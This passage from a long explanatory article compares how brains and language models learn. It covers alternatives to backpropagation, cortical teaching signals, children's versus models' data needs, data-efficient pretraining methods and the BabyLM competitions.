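| Target propagation (best version), 2018 | 94.56% | 49.07% |
| Feedback alignment, 2018 | 82.54% | 49.07% |
| Predictive coding, 2026 | 13.23% | 12.2% |

Part of the improvement comes from Kerjan and colleagues' use of a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image. Bartunov and colleagues had left such networks out of their tests of the substitutes because separate neurons in a brain would have to keep exactly equal synapses. The most accurate version also compares two settled states, one nudged towards the right answer and one nudged away from it, which is hard to justify biologically. A version that needs only one state was still competitive.

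On a shrunken version of ImageNet, Kerjan and colleagues found that nudging clearly beat directly setting the outputs closer to the correct answer. The brain-inspired rule that has scaled best is therefore one designed to approximate the gradient, which gives some support to the view that the brain does the same. Song and colleagues' largest image test was CIFAR-10, a much easier set of small images, so the advantages they report may not carry over to harder problems.

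These were all image classifiers. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) treats language models trained on trillions of tokens as an even more distant goal than ImageNet.

### Teaching signals in the cortex

It is hard to test whether the cortex sends individual neurons their own teaching signals, because researchers rarely know how a given neuron affects an animal's performance. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing the neurons' effects themselves. They connected two groups of four or five neurons in each mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards an angle that earned a reward, and activity in the other turned it away. Six mice learned the task.

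The researchers recorded activity near the cell body and further along the dendrite, and calculated whether the dendritic signal was stronger or weaker than the cell body's activity would predict. In all six mice, when the error was shrinking, dendritic signals were relatively strong in the helpful group and relatively weak in the unhelpful one. When the error was growing, the pattern reversed. A single error signal broadcast to every neuron would have affected both groups in the same way.

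When the researchers activated inhibitory neurons that suppress the dendrites, the pattern disappeared and learning worsened. The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. The McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* contrasts these signals with chemicals such as dopamine, which reach large groups of neurons indiscriminately.

This is the most direct evidence so far that neurons in the cortex receive individual, signed feedback, which critics of backpropagation thought implausible. It does not show that the cortex runs backpropagation, since target propagation also uses signals tailored to each neuron. The dendritic signals followed the rate at which the error was changing, whereas classical backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues leave open how much the signals change synapses and how much they help the mouse control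 the pattern from moment to moment. The suppression experiment can't separate these effects because it reduced dendritic activity in general.

In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) designed a task to separate two of these possibilities. They recorded activity in the frontal cortex of mice as the mice learned to change a skilled movement. Only some of the mice's errors led to a corrective movement, so the researchers could distinguish activity related to the error from activity related to correcting it.

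### Learning from a single event

Some changes in the brain look very little like gradient descent. The hippocampus, a region important for memory, contains place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis* describes how Bittner and colleagues (2017), and later researchers, created place cells in mice running on a treadmill by injecting a strong current into a neuron. The current caused a long rise in voltage called a plateau potential. After a single plateau, the neuron fired at the place where the mouse had been within a few seconds of the plateau. A second plateau nearby moved this location, and one further away added another.

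In Hebbian learning, the classic account of how synapses change, a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are repeatedly active together, within milliseconds of each other in the best-known version. *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain* explains that a newer form of plasticity, called behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity, needs neither repetition nor simultaneous activity on both sides. The size and direction of the change depend on the synapse's current strength. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* found that weak inputs get stronger and strong ones get weaker.

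The process can occur without researchers injecting current. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* reports that silent neurons became place cells within a single lap as mice learned. The biological mechanism remains unclear, though *Rapid memory encoding in a recurrent network model* notes that input from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex can trigger a plateau. That input may act as a kind of teaching signal, but nobody has shown that it carries the gradient of a loss.

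A training program could make one very large change after a single example, but that would risk damaging what the network had learned from other examples. Standard training therefore takes small steps, each averaged over many examples.

### Whether the rule determines what is learned

In a 2020 review, *Backpropagation and the Brain*, Timothy Lillicrap, Adam Santoro and colleagues argued that the brain may approximate backpropagation through a different mechanism. In their proposal, feedback connections change neural activity, and synapses use the resulting differences in activity as a local substitute for the error. Yuan (2020), in *New Hinton Nature Paper Revisits Backpropagation*, quotes their argument that natural selection would favour "getting as close as possible to computing the gradients" that efficient learning needs.

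Song and colleagues object that backpropagation needs many more exposures than a brain does and overwrites old knowledge, so they question whether theories of the brain should be judged by how closely they match it. Qianli Liao, a neuroscientist at MIT, objects to hand-designed learning rules in general. He argues that a brain has no outside designer, so a model of biological learning should organise itself too. *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (Michalowski, 2026) describes a study in which Liao and colleagues gave randomly connected units simple rules for changing their connections, and the network built its own machinery for learning. Even if both objections are right, evolution or self-organisation could still have arrived at something close to a gradient.

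Different update rules can lead to the same knowledge. If the two-weight network learns by backpropagation in small steps, it ends with weights of about 0.93 and 2.15. With random feedback of −0.7, it ends with about −2.1 and −0.95. Both networks double any input, despite their very different weights. Kerjan and colleagues' result suggests that something similar can happen at a much larger scale, although two networks with similar error rates may still make different mistakes.

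Comparisons with brain recordings don't yet show which learning rule the brain uses. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared brain scans with image networks trained by four learning rules and with an untrained network. At high resolution, the untrained network matched the primary visual cortex (V1) better than the one trained by backpropagation. Some of the match must come from the architecture, as with the untrained language models that Schrimpf and colleagues tested.

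When the data leave several answers open, the learning rule can still influence which one a large network reaches. It also affects how much a network learns from each example and how much it forgets. The difference between how synapses change and how gradient descent changes weights is therefore weak evidence that people and models end up with different knowledge, but it is plausibly part of the reason people need less data.

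## How much data each learner needs

Researchers can't record every word a child hears, so they sample and extrapolate. The psychologist Michael Frank puts the rough upper limit at a million words a month, and children in homes with little talk may hear a tenth of that. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), Frank calculates totals by age and includes as many as 200 million additional words for a twenty-year-old who has read two or three books a week for much of the time since childhood. The last column of the table shows DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion pretraining tokens divided by each total.

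| Person | Words so far | Ratio to DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, low estimate | 6 million | 5,500,000 |
| Five-year-old, high estimate | 60 million | 550,000 |
| Twenty-year-old, low estimate | 30 million | 1,100,000 |
| Twenty-year-old, high estimate, speech only | 200 million | 165,000 |
| Twenty-year-old, high estimate, with reading | 400 million | about 80,000 |

The ratios are somewhat too high because many words take more than one token. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives an approximate upper limit of 30 to 40 million words by age three, which is the same rate of about a million a month.

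The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar total in his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He assumes that a person hears or reads 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million by adulthood. He puts the training data of the strongest models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference "close to a million fold". That phrase fits only the top of his range, since the ratio is 50,000 with 10 trillion tokens, 500,000 with 100 trillion, and a million with 200 trillion. The largest disclosed total listed in the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* is 40 trillion, for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, though companies with closed models may use more.

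Data efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level. None of these ratios measures it, because the strongest models know more facts and languages than any adult, and developers keep training them long after they can write fluent English. A better comparison would measure how much text a model needs to do what a five-year-old does. The amount is still probably far more than the child needed, since Frank reports that models trained on human-like amounts of text produced incoherent continuations at best and could not pick up a new task from their input.

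### Could a larger network close the gap?

The human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, many more than the number of weights in any language model whose size is known. Larger models learn more from each token, so people may need less data simply because they have bigger networks.

Patel argues that the scaling law rules this out, because a larger network lowers only the size penalty, A/N^α, and not the data penalty, B/D^β. On a fixed computing budget, a developer who makes the model 1 percent larger has to use about 1 percent less data. This lowers the size penalty by about α percent of itself and raises the data penalty by about β percent of itself. At the best division of the budget the two changes cancel:

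α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

The size penalty is therefore β/α times the data penalty. An infinitely large network would have no size penalty, so it could have a data penalty 1 + β/α times as large and still reach the same loss. The data penalty is proportional to 1/D^β, so the amount of data could shrink by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This factor is about 8.5 with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants (α = 0.34, β = 0.28) and about 7 with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected ones (0.35 and 0.37). Patel rounds it to 10. Even an infinitely large network would reduce a 50,000-fold gap only to about 6,000-fold.

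The derivation assumes a model of the best size for its computing budget, but many models are smaller than that. For the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, trained on 800 tokens per weight, the corrected formula gives a roughly 90-fold saving in tokens, because most of the model's reducible loss comes from its small size. Olmo 3 used about 28,000 times as many tokens as Patel's adult, so a gap of about 300 times would remain after that saving.

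Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve from current models. His algebra is right, but the formula describes training in which a model sees each piece of text about once. Someone training a model on 200 million tokens with plenty of computing power would repeat them many times.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether the formula still holds in that situation. Because the formula adds the two penalties separately, it implies that training on 100 million tokens instead of 400 million should raise the loss of a large model by exactly as much as that of a small one. In models with between 72 million and 1.4 billion weights, the increase grew with size. The formula is therefore wrong when data are scarce, and the factor of 8.5 isn't reliable. This error doesn't make it more likely that size will close the gap, because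 if larger models lose more when text is scarce, extra size helps less in the conditions where it would have to replace text.

### Getting more out of a fixed text

When developers run short of new text, they can train a model on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, which found that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text, but that the benefit fell quickly after that. With too many passes a model overfits, meaning its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on unseen text rises.

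Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model a developer could train with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of web text, about Patel's figure for a human lifetime. The usual training method reached a loss of 3.75 at best. They then increased weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, making it harder for the network to memorise particular passages. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With stronger weight decay, the loss kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

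Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further with an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same text from different random starting points, whose predictions are averaged. They estimated that the loss would approach 3.17 as the number and size of the models grew. The usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach that loss. The best ensemble they built, five models of 1.4 billion weights each, did as well as the usual recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. A developer doesn't have to run the whole ensemble afterwards. A single small model trained partly on text written by an ensemble of eight kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

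In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain so far, using 100 million tokens. Their method repeatedly raises and lowers the size of the training steps and saves a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. After a few cycles, each new copy also learns to match the previous copy's probabilities. The final prediction is a weighted average of many copies' predictions, with the weights chosen on text that none of the copies trained on.

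Two other methods change the text. Xu and colleagues added a second training loss computed on text with some input tokens hidden, which discourages a model from relying on accidental details of a passage. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a separate model, Llama 3.1, rewrite each document up to 32 times or insert explanations between its parts. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so some of the benefit may come from text outside the 200 million tokens.

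| Method | Real text | Worth how many times the data | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 200 million tokens | 2.09 (limit 2.29) | usual recipe |
| Weight decay and ensembles | 200 million | 3.75 (limit 5.17) | usual recipe |
| Hidden input tokens | 200–400 million | about 1.3 | strong weight decay |
| Rewritten or expanded documents | 200 million | 1.48 to 1.80 | tuned repetition and weight decay |
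| q0 | 100 million | 12.9 on loss, 16 on test accuracy | nanochat, a simple public recipe |

The rows use different baselines, so they can't be multiplied together or ranked strictly. An ordinary ensemble already scored about 10 on q0's scale, so the new method contributed much less than 12.9 suggests. The resulting model is still weak. It correctly answered 49 percent of ARC-Easy, a set of easy school science questions, most with four options.

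These gains require a lot of computation. The most accurate version of q0 made 960 passes in total over its 100 million tokens of text, which amounts to training on 96 billion tokens. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) found that repetition works better with smaller batches, probably because the extra randomness in each update discourages memorising. Smaller batches, along with other changes such as cutting the documents into new sequences on every pass, raised the most useful number of passes from 8 to 32 for a model with 1.5 billion weights, and from 40 to 240 for one with 153 million. But smaller batches require more updates, which have to happen one after another. Min estimates that a 70-billion-weight model with 10 trillion unique tokens could take over 20 years to train this way. When new text is available, using it takes less computation than repeating old text.

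Better recipes can therefore make a lifetime's worth of words as useful for training as perhaps ten times as many, but the gap between the data used by models and people is a factor of at least tens of thousands. Multiplying the best figure, 16, by the 8.5 from an infinite network would give about 140, but this counts some of the benefit twice, because the recipes already use very large models for the amount of text. Most of this research is recent, and there is no reason to think it has reached a limit. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that the gains would persist with more data, but their experiments used at most 1.6 billion tokens, about 20,000 times less than DeepSeek-V4's total.

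### Evolution as earlier training

If evolution counts as pretraining, a child's few million words are more like the small datasets that developers use at the end.

Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold the result of such training. It has about 3 billion base pairs, which can carry two bits each, or 750 megabytes in total. (Patel says 3 gigabytes, which allows a whole byte for each pair.) That is one bit for every 17,000 of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, so evolution can't have set the strengths of individual synapses the way pretraining sets weights.

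Evolution could still have supplied rules for building a brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that genomes encode wiring rules that let animals do many things with little or no learning. A short rule, such as one that connects neighbouring points in the eye to neighbouring points in the brain, can arrange a vast number of synapses. Genes could also specify what a child tries to achieve or finds interesting. Patel himself thinks evolution probably found good objectives and settings for learning, while the equivalent of training a model's weights happens during life.

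There is some evidence from machines that a simple built-in objective can make a large difference. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives the example of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with such rare rewards that programs learning by trial and error used to make almost no progress. Agent57, a program that also received rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on this game and 56 others. It needed far more practice than a person does, so curiosity alone doesn't explain human learning.

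The human genome is therefore too small to hold as much knowledge as a pretrained model, but it is easily large enough to encode an inherited way of learning. If the human advantage comes from this inherited way of learning, the gap in lifetime data is still real, and a child needs less text because evolution has better equipped the child to learn from it.

### What the other senses add

Children also see, hear and touch the things that people talk about. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain over 50 times as much data as 10 trillion tokens of text contain. The LessWrong post corrects his figure for how much each nerve fibre carries, adjusts for the overlap between the two eyes, and extends the estimate to age twelve. The result is about 2.4 × 10^15 bits, or 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text.

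By this estimate, the child has had more data than the model. But it counts every bit of visual input as equally useful, and a child who looks at the same kitchen every morning learns little from most of what she sees there. Patel puts all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The post's figure is equivalent to 600 trillion tokens at its assumed four bits per token, at least several hundred times more. Counting bits can't settle the dispute, since neither number measures how much of the input a child can learn from.

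People who lack a sense provide a better test. One commenter on the post estimates that over 99 percent of sensory data is visual, and points out that people born blind are just as intelligent as sighted people. If the volume of what people see explained how they learn so much from so few words, blindness should drastically reduce general intelligence. Patel makes the same argument about blind and deaf people. It is a strong argument against volume as the explanation, but a weaker one against experience of the world in general, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around and talks with people, and even a child who is both deaf and blind can explore by touch.

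Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens, but he gives no measurements. A deaf child whose family signs fluently may receive about as much language as a hearing child. The claim is more plausible for deaf children with little access to signing, but one would also need to know how their language develops, not just how much they receive.

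Adding pictures to a model's training hasn't yet produced a clear answer either. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes a competition to train language models on 10 million or 100 million words. In the first year the competition had a track for images and text, no entry in that track beat the organisers' baseline models. But captioned pictures are a poor substitute for a child's experience, because the model can't pick anything up or choose where to look.

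### Starting out and adding one more skill

Models still need many examples to learn new skills after their initial training, which Patel thinks is the more serious problem. Evolution and the senses wouldn't explain this, even if they explained why a model needs trillions of tokens to get started. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, whereas AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking guides for each skill they want a model to have. In reinforcement learning, a model may also attempt the same task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice.

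Some examples of fast human learning depend heavily on what people already know. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018) in which people played a simple video game with ladders, platforms and monsters. Players normally finished in under two minutes, but took over twenty minutes when the researchers disguised the objects so that players couldn't recognize them. Most of these changes had little effect on a learning program tested on a similar game, because it had no prior knowledge of the objects.

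Patel notes that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, but the teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move. Even counting those years, Patel finds that self-driving systems have used 1,000 to 10,000 times more data. The LessWrong post attributes part of this gap to the computer in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion weights, and a small model needs more data to perform as well as a larger one.

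Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose views the post criticises, replied in the comments that the comparison is still fair because no one can take a general learning program, give it the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. He argues that companies would have done this if they could, since it would be far easier than what they do now. The post's author thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of driving, but nobody has tried this.

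There is some direct evidence that language models need part of their extra data because their training is wasteful. Kim and colleagues took Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion weights that Meta had already pretrained, and trained it further on mathematical text. With the standard settings and 4 billion tokens, it averaged 31 percent on three mathematics tests. Smaller batches and repeated passes over the text raised this to 36 percent, and an ensemble of eight such models reached 41 percent. That was slightly better than the 39 percent from standard training on the full 73 billion tokens, and Kim and colleagues reported a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. But 4 billion tokens is 20 times as many as Patel's adult has met in a lifetime across all subjects.

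Models sometimes need very little data for a new task. Given the documentation for an unfamiliar programming tool, a strong model can often use the tool correctly straight away. Its weights don't change, so it keeps this knowledge only while the documentation is in its input.

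## What models learn from the language children hear

Language models train on far more language than children hear, so it is hard to tell whether they learn differently or just learn from more data. One way to find out is to train a small model on roughly as much language as a child hears, then compare its grammar, vocabulary and mistakes with a child's.

### The BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM competition, held every year since 2023, has separate tracks that limit training data to 10 million and 100 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process sentences much as adults do. That amount falls between the competition's two limits.

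*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out this year's rules for the BabyLM competition and its standard training text. Of the text's 100 million words, 28.4 million come from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children. The rest are children's stories (25.5 million), film subtitles (21.8 million), Simple English Wikipedia (15.3 million) and other conversations (about 8 million). Entrants may use different text. Since 2025 they have been limited to about ten passes over their text, because the organisers consider hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child. Ten passes over 100 million words still come to a billion, more than twice the highest estimate of what a twenty-year-old who reads a lot has heard or read.

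The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence the higher probability, or equivalently the lower total surprisal. Random guessing would score 0.5. Twenty paid readers judged 335 pairs each. Individual readers scored about 0.9, and their pooled judgments scored 0.96.

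Some linguists object that people can recognise a bad sentence without seeing a good one beside it, so testing models on minimal pairs holds them to a lower standard. Defenders usually reply that a sentence's probability depends mostly on its meaning, and that comparing two sentences with nearly the same meaning removes most of this effect.

### Grammar from 10 or 100 million words

The table gives BLiMP scores that Bazin and colleagues collected from several studies.

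| Model | What it learns to predict | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | hidden words and next words | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| ELC-BERT | hidden words | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| MiniBERTa | hidden words | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 | next words | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Bazin and colleagues give GPT-BERT's score for 10 million words as 0.81 in their text but 0.71 in their table, so the figure is uncertain. ELC-BERT's score of 0.80 suggests that the best score with that much text is about 0.8 either way. With 100 million words, the best model scores a few points below an individual reader and ten points below the pooled readers. Ten times as much text adds only five to nine points, so much of the learning happens in the first 10 million words.

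Models that fill in hidden words can use the text on both sides of the gap. GPT-2, like a listener, has only the earlier words, and it scored lowest. So the training objective that most resembles listening has not extracted the most grammar from a small amount of text. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, though, because the two top models were competition winners with specially tuned designs. The winning GPT-BERT entry also took two thirds of its text from outside the standard collection, which left only about 10 percent child-directed speech.

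BLiMP covers grammar that appears in almost any text. A newer test, PoSH-Bench, has 4,500 minimal pairs on constructions that children master early, although they seldom hear the examples that would settle the rule. For instance, English speakers shorten "Who do you want to invite?" to "Who do you wanna invite?", but they don't say "Who do you wanna come?" GPT-2 scored 0.65 on PoSH-Bench after training on 10 million words, three quarters of them transcribed speech, and 0.69 after 50 million.

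The models did worst on forming questions. To turn a statement into a yes/no question, English speakers move an auxiliary verb such as "does" to the front. A learner who hears only simple questions could conclude that the rule is to move the first auxiliary or the main clause's auxiliary. The rules differ for "Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does Mary who doesn't like her car like her bike?" Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't Mary who like her car does like her bike?" In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained two networks on 9.6 million words from CHILDES and tested them on sentences like this. The transformer followed the correct rule in 26 percent of cases and the recurrent network in 15 percent.

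### Whether children need innate grammar

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be, because the language they hear is consistent with infinitely many grammars, yet they reliably learn the same complex rules. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

A transformer has no built-in grammar, yet large ones write fluent, grammatical text. Bazin and colleagues name Steven Piantadosi (2023) and Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald (2025) among the researchers who hold that language models refute Chomsky's argument. These researchers have a strong case against the claim that no general-purpose learner could acquire grammar from examples alone, because large models evidently do.

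Chomsky's defenders can reply that a child doesn't get trillions of words. Bazin and colleagues agree that this matters. They say the results at BabyLM's scale don't refute Chomsky's argument, because models still need far more text than a child hears to score consistently well. They add that the results don't support innate grammar either, since a failure by today's models doesn't show that every learner without innate grammar would fail.

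There are other reasons to treat the failure as weak evidence. Small models are trained without sensory input or conversation, and the gains from stronger weight decay and ensembles suggest that their training may waste data. Someone who agrees with Piantadosi could also point out that BLiMP scores are already close to those of individual readers.

Better scores on BLiMP may not bring better scores on the disputed constructions. The models were about as bad at forming questions after 50 million words as after 10 million, and their accuracy on sentences with question words such as "who" sometimes fell. Another experiment suggests that part of the problem is how models generalise. Researchers gave models sentences whose labels fitted two rules, one about surface order (whether "the" comes before "a") and one about grammar (whether the main verb ends in "-ing"), then tested them on sentences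 where the rules disagreed. On a scale from −1 (always following the surface rule) to 1 (always following the grammatical rule), ELC-BERT scored −0.01 after 10 million words and 0.10 after 100 million. Most entries in the first BabyLM competition scored below zero.

A child who favoured grammatical rules from the start would need fewer examples to find the right one. This preference could be innate, as Chomsky proposed, or come from understanding what speakers mean. These experiments can't distinguish the two explanations, because the models had neither an innate preference nor that understanding.

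### Child-directed speech and the order of lessons

Adults usually speak to small children in short, repetitive sentences about things nearby. If this kind of speech helps children learn, it might also help models, but the evidence is inconsistent. GPT-2 models scored 0.61 on BLiMP, a grammar test, whether their 4.3 million words of training text came from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children, or from Wikipedia. Both also scored 0.61 on Zorro, a similar test that uses only words common in speech to children. But on PoSH-Bench, with 10 million words of training text, models trained on mostly spoken language scored 0.65, while those trained on Wikipedia scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

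Different kinds of text may teach models different things. *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025), which assembles child-appropriate text in 45 languages, cites a German study in which complex sentences helped models learn syntax and fragments helped them learn words. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off in a model trained on 10 million words of dialogue between children and their caregivers. The model scored 56 percent on BLiMP, a grammar test, compared with 72 percent for a baseline model, but it was better at telling a child's real reply from a random one (64 percent against 58). Further training on pairs of good and bad replies raised its score on the reply test to 68 percent but did not improve its grammar.

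Bazin and colleagues conclude that models and infants learn by different computations, since a good model of a child should be sensitive to the kind of language children hear. But Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little speech directed at them and still learn their language, which weakens this inference. Bazin and colleagues answer that all these children learn from speech of some kind, so the share of speech in the training text should at least matter. However, a transcript leaves out tone of voice, gestures and the object under discussion, which may be what makes speech useful to a child.

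Children also hear simpler language first, so many BabyLM entrants have tried curriculum learning, which presents easy material before hard. They have sorted sentences by length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity, with no consistent improvement. Ordering examples by their measured effect on the model's predictions makes a larger difference, though probably nothing similar happens in a child. Frank notes that parents don't typically tune their speech to a child's level of development, so a carefully graded curriculum may not be part of how children learn.

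### The 2026 entries

The workshop for the fourth BabyLM competition is due in Budapest in late October 2026. So far, most evidence of how entrants did comes from their own papers. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best English BLiMP score in the standard 100-million-word track was 80.75 percent on 6 May, well before the deadline. A new multilingual track allows 100 million words divided among English, Dutch and Chinese. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, report that their model ranked first in that track when they submitted it, 11 points above its baseline.

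Edman and Fraser used a large language model to summarise the English training text and translate it into the other two languages. This usefully gets more out of a fixed number of words. It is weaker evidence about how children learn, because the large model had already learned from far more text than the rules allow, and some of that knowledge presumably reached the smaller model being trained through the summaries and translations.

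A separate competition for Chinese drew 18 teams, each limited to 102 million words of training text. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner scored 91.6 on questions about the structure and pronunciation of characters, while the organisers' small baselines scored at most 52.5. The winner's developers had added facts about characters to its training text. On language understanding, the best entry scored 61.0, compared with 57.7 for the organisers' best small baseline and 66.0 for an older Chinese model trained on much more text. Most of the winner's advantage therefore came from facts about characters, which schoolchildren study explicitly.

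The main competition also compares models with people more directly. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists tests of whether a model's surprisal predicts human reading times and whether a model learns words in the same order as children.

### Why later words take children fewer examples

A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. In his 2026 comparison of children and models, Frank measured how fast children go from needing many hearings to needing few. He used checklists on which parents had marked the words their child said. The checklists, at least three per child, covered 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese.

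Frank started from an accumulator model, in which each word is a bucket and each time the child hears the word adds a drop. The child learns the word when the bucket is full, and some words have bigger buckets than others. He wrote the probability that a child says a word in terms of the child's ability θ and the word's difficulty δ:

P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

Ability grows with age t:

θ = ξ + κ · log(t/a₀) + log H

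Here ξ is the child's basic efficiency, a₀ is a fixed reference age, H is a constant number of waking hours and κ is the acceleration exponent. The formulas imply that the odds of a child saying a given word are proportional to age raised to the power κ. If κ is 1, every drop is the same size and the odds grow in proportion to the amount of language heard. If κ is greater than 1, later drops are bigger.

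The exponent was between 10.6 and 13.3 in the five groups of children Frank studied. Suppose a girl of 20 months has a 50 percent chance of saying "spoon". By 22 months she has heard about 10 percent more language. An exponent of 1 would raise her odds by 10 percent, bringing the probability to 52 percent. An exponent of 10.6 would multiply her odds by 2.7, bringing it to 73 percent.

Babies hear speech for months before they can say anything. This delay alone makes growth look faster once it begins, but it can account for only a small part of the result. If children gained nothing before nine months and then learned at a steady rate, the exponent at 20 months would be about 1.8.

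Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of child-directed speech, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. He measured how quickly each word's surprisal fell during training and across separate models trained on increasing amounts of text. Both methods gave exponents of around 1. The scaling law predicts this kind of steady return, because each doubling of the text removes the same share of the data penalty, about 23 percent with the corrected constants. When Frank converted the children's vocabularies to a comparable measure, the share they gained from new experience increased as they got older.

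Frank suggests that these accelerating returns may help explain why children need so much less data than language models. Returns may accelerate because children remember more and recognise words faster as their brains mature. Children may also learn how to learn, using the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. A language model's pretraining has no equivalent of brain maturation, and it isn't clear how far it teaches the model how to learn.

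The study doesn't test what causes the pattern, because Frank only fitted statistical models to existing records. Parents' reports also don't separate knowing a word from being able to say it, so some of the acceleration may reflect better pronunciation or more talkative children. The comparison with models is inexact too, because it sets the words a child says against the probability a network gives to a word in a text. But Frank applied the same word-by-word calculation to both, and the children's exponents were still far higher.

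### Learning words from a child's point of view

GPT-2 and the BabyLM models were trained only on text. Video from head cameras worn by children can add what was in view when the words were spoken. If a banana is often visible when someone says "banana", a learner can gradually link the word to the fruit, which psychologists call cross-situational learning.

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a neural network on about 60 hours of video from one child, taken from SAYCam, a collection of about 400 hours recorded by three children. The network learned to give a word and an image similar representations if they had occurred together, and different ones if not. It could then match words with photographs of objects, including photographs from outside the video. A follow-up using the other two children's recordings found similar learning, though accuracy varied.

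Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) used the same approach on a much larger collection, BabyView, in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*. They trained a model on 2,441 hours of video from 48 children and tested whether it could pick the right photograph out of four for each of 60 common objects. Guessing would score 25 percent. The model scored 81.6 percent with a vision network already trained on about 1.7 billion internet images. With a vision network trained only on the children's video, it scored above chance but far lower, however much data it had.

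The video-trained vision network could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly, so it had learned something about objects. Its representations were much less useful for finding a named object in a cluttered room. The internet-trained network also did better when the test pictures came from home videos, even though those pictures should have favoured the video-trained one.

Much of what children hear also doesn't help them name objects. An automatic rating found that the speech referred to something visible in only 10 percent of the frames, and human checks suggested a figure nearer 16 percent. Training on these frames alone raised the best score to 88.8 percent. Frank and colleagues found that the models still didn't progress as a child does. A one-year-old has had more hours of experience than the models had but recognises few of the test words, then improves much faster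 in the second year.

A related competition, EgoBabyVLM, requires entrants to train every part of their model only on 863 hours of BabyView, without internet images. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested two standard designs on two-choice questions about nouns, adjectives and simple grammar. The designs scored 53.6 and 50.5 percent, where guessing gives 50. They scored 66.5 and 61.9 percent after training on a similar quantity of captioned photographs.

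Lin and colleagues blame the loose connection between speech and scene in the children's video. To test this, they shuffled the captions of the photographs. The better design fell to chance when every caption was wrong, but still scored 61.2 percent when three quarters of them were shuffled. A learner can therefore tolerate a lot of irrelevant speech. Poor vision is probably a second obstacle, as Frank and colleagues' results also suggest. The comparison is rough because captions are longer and more descriptive than talk at home.

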